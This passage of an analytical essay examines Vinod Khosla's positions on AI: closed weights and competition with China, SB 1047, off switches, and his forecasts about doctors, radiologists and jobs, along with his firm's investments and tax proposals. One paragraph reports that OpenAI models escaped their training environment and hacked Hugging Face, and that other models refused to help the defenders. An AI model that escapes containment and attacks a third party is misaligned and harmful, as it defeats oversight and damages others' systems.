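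Withholding weights from China helps only if China cannot get an equally good model some other way. It could steal the weights, train its own model, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Khosla's response to theft is government help with security. To stop China from building equally good models, he backed American limits on selling it advanced chips when he spoke at Cerebral Valley, and he wanted to open immigration to anyone with talent in AI. These measures matter at least as much as secrecy, because a rival with plenty of chips and researchers doesn't need American weights. By March 2026, though, he told an interviewer that he "mostly" agreed with President Trump's approach to AI. Gordon notes that Trump had by then rolled back some of the restrictions and was considering letting Nvidia sell a limited number of AI chips to Chinese customers.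 Gordon also suggests that the controls may have pushed China into making more of its own chips, which would make the controls less effective over time.

Distillation is harder for Khosla to deal with because it doesn't require espionage, and a company that sells access to a model has to let its customers read the answers. In 2026 Anthropic formally accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. If the accusation is true, the three developers learned a lot from Claude without having its weights.

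It would also count against Andreessen's guess about nightly downloads, because a company that had Claude's weights would hardly need to ask it enormous numbers of questions. The Chinese state could have stolen weights and kept them from its own companies, but that would make little sense if it wanted to win a commercial race.

Even if Andreessen was right that AI laboratories are easy to steal from, the natural response is to improve their security, as Khosla proposed. One government might steal the weights, but publishing them would certainly make them available to every government, and to the criminals Andreessen accepts in his essay as a real danger. His stronger point is that a few companies should not control the technology. LeCun made the same case to Khosla, arguing that people need a wide variety of AI assistants and that only open models can supply it. Khosla's argument about China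 does not address this point.

### What happened to China's open models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. OpenAI had first shown o1 about four months earlier and never published its weights. Altman then said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August 2025 the company released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were not its best models, so Khosla could accept their release without contradicting himself, but the company he had defended was now publishing the weights of some models.

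That autumn Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, said that open-source AI was "China's game right now", and he considered this a problem for the United States and its allies (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'*). Andreessen has discussed why open source complicates the competition with China in an episode of The a16z Show with Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco.

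The largest shock came in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights within two weeks. Within a day, K3 led a ranking for front-end coding (building what users see on a website), ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TNW. It ranked third on a broader index of intelligence. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models at about 90% of the capability of American ones, at lower prices.

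Khosla could say that the best American models were still slightly ahead overall, and that a small lead is roughly what he hoped for in 2023. If OpenAI and Anthropic had published everything, there would be no lead, so secrecy has probably slowed China's catching up, though it is hard to say by how much because chips, talent and money also affect the gap. But he wanted that extra time so that American technology and values would spread around the world, and this has gone less well. Companies outside China now build products on Chinese models because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. In the interview with Joaquin he said of Chinese research, "I'd prefer it if they published their research and we didn't." That has largely happened, and China has gained customers as a result.

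Publishing the weights also helps Moonshot with its shortage of computing power, because other companies can run the model on their own machines. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand exceeded its capacity. Limits on chip sales may therefore make openness more attractive to Chinese developers, an outcome that neither Khosla nor Andreessen discussed in 2024.

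Washington's reaction to Kimi K3 split the American industry. The Treasury threatened sanctions, and Anthropic's policy chief called for the government to step in. More than 200 startups and investors formed a "Little Tech Alliance" to oppose any ban on Chinese open models, according to *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026). Its members included leaders from Replit, a coding company that Khosla Ventures had backed at a $1 billion valuation and whose leaders want to keep using Chinese open models. Khosla's firm also owns part of a company that sells closed models.

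Weber and Renbarger also describe an incident that supports Andreessen's view of open models as a defence. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that some of its newest models had escaped their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face's security staff tried to fight off the attack, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help because of their safeguards against hacking, so the staff turned to GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One incident can't settle the matter, and attackers can use open models too, but defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse.

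### Safety research, off switches and treaties

Khosla opposes aggressive regulation of AI, but not all regulation. At Cerebral Valley he called President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "okay" and was glad that it took some account of competition with China. In his 2024 essay he goes further and calls for safety spending and compulsory off switches, but he dismisses international treaties because he thinks nobody could verify them.

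An off switch works only on a system that its developer controls. OpenAI can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but Moonshot cannot shut down copies of Kimi on other people's computers. This is arguably a better reason to keep the most dangerous models closed than the Manhattan Project comparison, because it would hold even if China were not a rival. Khosla's position also needs more regulation than he tends to admit, because a government that made off switches compulsory would have to define which systems need one, decide what counts as a successful test and punish companies that ignore the rule.

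He dismisses treaties too quickly. He compares AI with the bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union did sign treaties on nuclear weapons, which they checked by satellite and later by sending inspectors. AI would be harder to check, since weights fit on a few drives and an inspector can't easily tell what a data centre is computing. But training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide. A treaty on the largest training runs might be partly verifiable, though China and the United States would both have to accept inspections, which may be the bigger obstacle.

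### Senate Bill 1047

Khosla was much harsher about SB 1047, a bill in his own state of California. Written by State Senator Scott Wiener, it would have required developers of the largest models to test them for severe dangers and to be able to shut them down. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener aimed to stop people using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, for chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, or for automated crime. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

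A month later, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference, Khosla called Wiener "clueless" about the national security dangers of AI. According to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*, he argued that a state legislator lacks the expertise to handle global risks, though he praised Wiener's work on housing. Wiener called the remarks arrogant and said he had worked on the bill with leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

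Khosla has a reasonable point about who should make the rules, since a state cannot conduct foreign policy and fifty different sets of AI laws would be a burden. But the bill's contents were close to his own proposals. It covered only the largest models and required testing and a way to shut them down. Critics said it would hurt open-source developers, but Khosla wanted to restrict those developers at the frontier anyway. Like Khosla, partners at Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, seven months after he and Andreessen quarrelled on X.

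### Vetting models and slowing down

In the December 2024 interview with Joaquin, Khosla said he was encouraged that OpenAI had delayed its latest model by a month or two so that national security agencies could vet it. He thought such vetting might even allow open models to coexist with national security. By July 2026 he sounded less keen on government checks. After the launch of Kimi K3, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed America's difficulties on blocked data centres, state regulations and the push for federal approval of frontier models before release. TNW reports that Khosla agreed.

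The two positions are compatible if Khosla favours voluntary vetting and opposes a legal requirement. But voluntary vetting depends on companies taking part, and he told Joaquin that Meta was not doing so. A company that skips the checks can also release its models sooner, which gives its competitors a reason to skip them too.

In May 2023, during debate over a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Khosla warned that China would benefit if America slowed or paused its research, according to Prakash (2023), in *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks*. He repeated the argument to Andreessen in 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and both Altman and Musk said they agreed, as CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported. Any response from Khosla drew little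 notice. His earlier remarks are a poor guide to his view of Amodei's call, because he made them before Altman, the head of OpenAI, had endorsed a slowdown.

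## Predictions about doctors and jobs, and the companies built on them

Khosla opposes slowing AI down partly because he expects so much from it. Since 2012 he has predicted when his hopes for it will be realized, starting with doctors. In Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (2017), he recalls looking for a nonprofit project in India and finding that no amount of money could create enough medical schools and professors to train the doctors the country needed within ten years.

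In January 2012, Khosla predicted in *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* that within 10 to 15 years his phone would give him a "far more accurate" medical opinion than the average physician. He wrote that people would eventually not need the average doctor, though the best 10 or 20% of doctors would have to help improve the software for at least two more decades. That August he told a health conference in San Francisco that machines could replace 80% of doctors, according to Liu (2012), a primary care doctor who attended.

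The table lists his main predictions, with each deadline counted from the date he spoke or wrote.

| When | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | A phone gives a better medical opinion than the average physician | 2022–2027 | Largely right on written cases, less settled for real patients |
| August 2012 | Machines could replace 80% of doctors | None given | Has not happened |
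| 2017 | AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2022 | Wrong |
| 2019 | Radiologists who still practise "will be killing patients every day" | 2029 | Not due, but looks unlikely |
| September 2024 | AI can do "80% of 80% of all jobs" | 2049 | Not due; he has since moved the date to about 2030 |
| September 2024 | A million two-legged robots, then a billion | 2034, then 2049 | About 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025 |
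| July 2025 | AI can do 80% of jobs, and later nobody needs to work | 2030, then 2040 | Not due |
| July 2025 | Almost everybody has a humanoid robot at home | The 2030s | Not due |
| March 2026 | AI can do 80% of jobs, "so two-thirds of all jobs" | About 2030 | Not due |
| March 2026 | A free AI doctor for the whole planet, more expert than any human | 2028–2029 | Not due |

Khosla judges his own forecasts generously. In a thread on his successful forecasts, which New India Abroad's *Indian-origin billionaire Khosla’s AI forecast nears reality* summarised, he wrote that in 2012 he had predicted machines would replace about 80% "of what doctors do". Liu heard this as 80% of doctors, and the magazine The New Atlantis reported it that way too. These are very different forecasts, because a doctor who hands over 80% of the work might see five times as many patients rather than lose the job.

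The prediction about accuracy has held up much better. In a 2024 trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Written cases leave out the difficulty of getting the right facts from a frightened patient, but models have improved a great deal since then. Khosla's prediction came true before his deadline for diagnosis from a written record.

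### The radiologists who did not leave

Radiology is a fairer test of replacement, because Khosla named a profession and a date. *Venture capitalist*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that he gave radiologists five years in a 2017 podcast. Two years later he called them "toast" and gave them ten years. According to Dworetzky (2019), Khosla reasoned that software would soon read images so well that nobody would need a human to do it. Geoffrey Hinton held a similar view, saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.

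Demand for radiologists has grown instead. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. One reason for the demand, according to Mousa, is that reading images takes up only about a third of their time. Fortune (2026) spoke to Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, who worried that talk of replacement might put off medical students. Training takes five or six years, so if students believe a wrong forecast, it could cause a shortage well after the forecast's deadline.

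The best evidence on what AI adds comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of them, while two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

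The result is good for AI but is weak evidence for the "toast" prediction. A radiologist still read every scan. The trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot rule out that the software would do better without people, but it does not support the claim that radiologists who keep practising will kill patients. It does show how AI could reduce the need for radiologists without replacing any of them outright. Interim results had found a 44% cut in reading workload. At that rate, hospitals would need to do nearly 80% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy.

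### What 80% of 80% means

In his March interview, transcribed in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), Khosla said "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs" would be "capable of being done by an AI". Since 80% is not two-thirds, he probably meant that AI could do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, which is 64% of all work if all jobs count equally (0.8 × 0.8).

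The 64% is a share of tasks, and the same share could mean very different numbers of lost jobs. Suppose five accountants each hand 80% of their work to AI. If their clients want no more accounting than before, one accountant can do the remaining work and the other four lose their jobs. If accounting becomes so cheap that clients want five times as much, all five stay. Headlines tend to omit this distinction. Munis (2026) is titled *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*, but Munis explains in the text that Khosla meant jobs AI would be capable of doing.

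In the 2024 essay on the Khosla Ventures website, Khosla also writes that a job AI can do is not necessarily one that "all societies will allow" it to do, and that each country will decide for itself. In March 2026 he gave the example of German companies, which have workers on their boards and which he said were unlikely to let AI replace jobs, whereas Chinese companies would. He deserves credit for this distinction, but it makes his forecast awkward to check. If most people still have jobs in 2030, he can say that the technology was ready and that politics held it back.

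His forecast has also changed considerably. In September 2024 he predicted 25 years. By July 2025 he was saying "within the next five years" (Lutz, 2025, *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*), and on another podcast that year he said three to five (New India Abroad, *AI could replace 80% of work in most jobs*). AI's rapid improvement in those ten months is a fair reason to shorten the forecast, but he cut nearly two decades from it without explaining why the earlier date had been so far off. He had moved his deadline for radiologists later, not earlier.

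Even the slower version would be about five times as fast as the decline in farm employment, Khosla's own comparison. Farming employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and 4% in 1970, a fall of about half a percentage point a year. Automating 64% of work in 25 years would be about 2.6 points a year. Khosla accepts that the change could be "very messy".

Khosla's robot forecasts don't fit together well. A million two-legged robots by 2034 looks achievable. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, and the total would reach a million by 2034 if annual shipments grew by a little over 40% a year. But the United States alone has more than 130 million households, so a robot for "almost everybody" in the 2030s would require over a hundred times that total. In 2024, he had not expected a billion robots worldwide until about 2049.

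### Evidence from the job market

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, reached a far lower figure that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He combined an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks with another that automating them would be profitable in about 23% of those cases, which leaves under 5% of tasks within ten years. He relied on studies of much weaker models, so his figure now looks too low. Checking whether automation is profitable is still useful, because employers have to find it worth paying for, and Khosla's 64% includes no such step.

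The changes so far are narrower than either man forecast. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the overall mix of jobs was not changing unusually fast. These findings can both be true because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. In August 2026, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed with Bill Gates that AI was displacing young workers first (*Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*).

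Khosla thinks each professional will at first supervise four or five AI "interns". But if AI does the work of human interns, it is hard to see how the next senior accountants and doctors will learn their jobs, and he does not address this. He might answer that AI will have taken over the senior jobs too before there is a shortage of people to fill them.

Khosla Ventures was an early investor in the payments company Block. In early 2026 Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut 40% of the staff, saying that "intelligence tools" had changed how to run a company, as Fortune (2026) reported. A chief executive would much rather credit AI than admit to hiring too many people, so Dorsey's explanation is weaker evidence than the payroll data.

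### If medical expertise became 90% cheaper

Khosla's 2024 essay includes a thought experiment about doctors' pay. The United States has about a million physicians earning $300,000 to $400,000 each, or roughly $350 billion a year in total. Khosla supposes that AI cuts the price of medical expertise by 90%. If people used the same amount, spending would fall to $35 billion. For spending to stay at $350 billion, they would have to use ten times as much.

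Khosla says it is "hard to know" whether they would. People won't break more legs because orthopaedic care is cheap, he writes, but they might well want more preventive care and therapy. In the 1970s and 1980s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment gave American families insurance plans that charged them different shares of their medical bills, and researchers concluded that a 10% fall in price raised use by about 2%. If that relationship held for a 90% price cut, use would rise by only about 60% and spending would fall to roughly $55 billion. This extrapolation is very uncertain, because nobody in the experiment could consult a doctor at any hour without leaving home. But a tenfold rise would take an enormous change in behaviour, at least in a country where most people can already see a doctor.

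Doctors could lose out even if spending didn't fall, because the money might go to whoever runs the AI. Their jobs depend on how much of each case still needs a person. If doctors still had to do a fifth of the work on each case, a fivefold rise in cases would keep them all employed. Khosla's argument is much stronger in rural India, where his interest began, because the alternative to an AI doctor there is often no doctor at all.

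### What the firm has bought

Khosla Ventures has backed these beliefs with money, although many of its companies sell to the very professionals Khosla expects AI to replace.

Khosla's favourite example in 2017 was Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli company. He told Xconomy that it would read any scan in India for a dollar, better than a radiologist and almost at once, where patients might otherwise wait a week. Zebra did not replace radiologists. The imaging company Nanox agreed in 2021 to buy it for up to $200 million, part of which depended on later milestones. In 2024 Khosla Ventures led a $50 million round for Rad AI, which drafts parts of radiologists' reports for them, an investment that relies on radiologists remaining in demand for years.

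Sword Health treats back and joint pain. Patients exercise at home while software tracks and corrects their movements, and a physical therapist oversees the treatment. Khosla Ventures led an early round in 2019, and by June 2025 investors valued Sword at $4 billion, making it one of the firm's clearest successes in medical AI. Khosla Ventures reports on its website that 67% of Sword's members are "pain free", but it gives no comparison group, and back pain often improves by itself.

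Curai is the company closest to the ideas in the 2012 essay. Khosla's son Neal co-founded it in 2017, and Khosla Ventures was an early backer. Patients describe their symptoms in a chat, and AI takes the history and suggests diagnoses. Licensed clinicians still make the decisions, although Vinod Khosla thought most patients could eventually do without a human doctor. Curai raised $27.5 million in 2020, far less than Sword raised.

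Forward tried to go further. It ran primary care clinics and, in November 2023, introduced the CarePod, a booth where patients could take tests and get advice from AI without a doctor in the room. It closed a year later, having raised about $650 million from investors including Khosla Ventures. Khosla Ventures had also backed Jawbone, whose wristband Khosla praised in the 2012 essay, disclosing his stake. He predicted that such a band would soon track his heart rate at all times. Watches now do that for millions of people, but Jawbone went into liquidation in 2017 and he lost the investment.

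Outside medicine, the firm led a $31 million round for Symbolica, announced in April 2024. Its founder, former Tesla engineer George Morgan, wanted to use category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure, to design models that reason well with far less data and computing power. If that worked, it would threaten companies like OpenAI, so the investment is partly a hedge. Symbolica has not produced a frontier model, and by early 2026 it was better known for software that gets other companies' models to solve reasoning puzzles.

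Basis comes closer to selling a worker. Its AI agents carry out whole accounting tasks, such as entering transactions and preparing tax returns, rather than only answering an accountant's questions. Khosla Ventures led a $34 million round in December 2024, and a later round in early 2026 valued Basis at more than $1 billion. Its customers are accounting firms whose staff check the results, which matches the "intern" stage Khosla described. Whether these firms keep as many accountants will be a better test of his forecast than Basis's valuation.

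### Paying for a world with less work

Khosla does not think markets will provide enough support for people who lose their jobs. In 2024 he wrote that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, "may be the best equalizer", though he accepted that it might be impractical today. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than the $2.6 trillion that federal income tax raises. He expects growth to cover the difference, and calculates that 5% a year for 50 years would bring output per person to about $1 million. His arithmetic is correct, but 2% growth would bring it to only around $230,000, so his solution depends on the same boom that is supposed to cause the job losses.

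By March 2026 he had a more immediate plan, which he called "tax neutral", to tax capital gains like wages and, from 2030, charge no federal income tax on people earning under $100,000. *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax* (Gioino, 2026) estimated that the exemption would cost at most $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year. That ceiling is probably far too high, because tax returns for 2022 show that people with incomes below about $100,000 paid some 13% of federal income tax, or roughly $270 billion.

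A more basic flaw in the plan is that a tax exemption does little or nothing for people who lose their jobs to AI, because they have little or no income to tax. Khosla fixed this in a June 2026 op-ed for the *Financial Times*, which appears in full in Kritik Bakis' *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026). The capital gains money would now go first to workers who lose income because of AI, and the rest would fund tax rebates for people earning under $75,000. After 2030 he would add a 20% tax on AI computing and robot labour, and later a national fund that owns shares in AI companies. Fortune (2026) had noted in April that OpenAI's policy proposals overlapped with his. To his credit, these taxes would fall on Khosla and the companies he owns.

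They seem unlikely to raise enough. He expects about $400 billion a year from capital gains, but investors choose when to sell, and many would wait. If they hold their assets until they die, current law wipes out the taxable gain for their heirs. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, studied a plan to raise the top capital gains rate to 39.6%. It found that the government would lose $33 billion over ten years if the rule for heirs stayed, and gain only $113 billion if the rule was repealed. The plan covered only people earning over $1 million, but they have a large share of the gains. Khosla does not mention the rule in the op-ed.

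Even if his estimates are right and the annual pot approaches $1 trillion by the late 2030s, an equal share would be about $2,900 per American. Khosla told *Fortune* that $30,000 might buy more in 2040 than $100,000 does now, which would make the payment worth around $9,800 in today's money. He also expects doctors, tutors and legal advice to be nearly free. That would help a great deal, but he says most of the $15 trillion Americans earn from work will disappear, and he concedes that housing is "the hardest problem". He hopes that by 2035 as many as 50 million people will run tiny businesses selling things with a human touch, but those businesses will need customers who have incomes.

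Munis reported that at a Washington forum in March 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell declined to take up the tax plan, saying Congress was "a little better at the near term". Khosla had told the same audience that politics was the "single biggest danger" to AI adoption, citing a New York bill that would stop AI from giving medical or legal advice. In July, after Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036, Khosla added the condition "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

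Khosla's plan requires governments to let AI into medicine, law and accounting by relaxing rules that protect the people who work there, and to tax the proceeds heavily enough to support those same people. He wants governments to start relaxing the rules now, but most of the taxes and support would begin between 2028 and the late 2030s. An accountant who believes his forecast therefore has good reason to ask for the support before the rules are relaxed.
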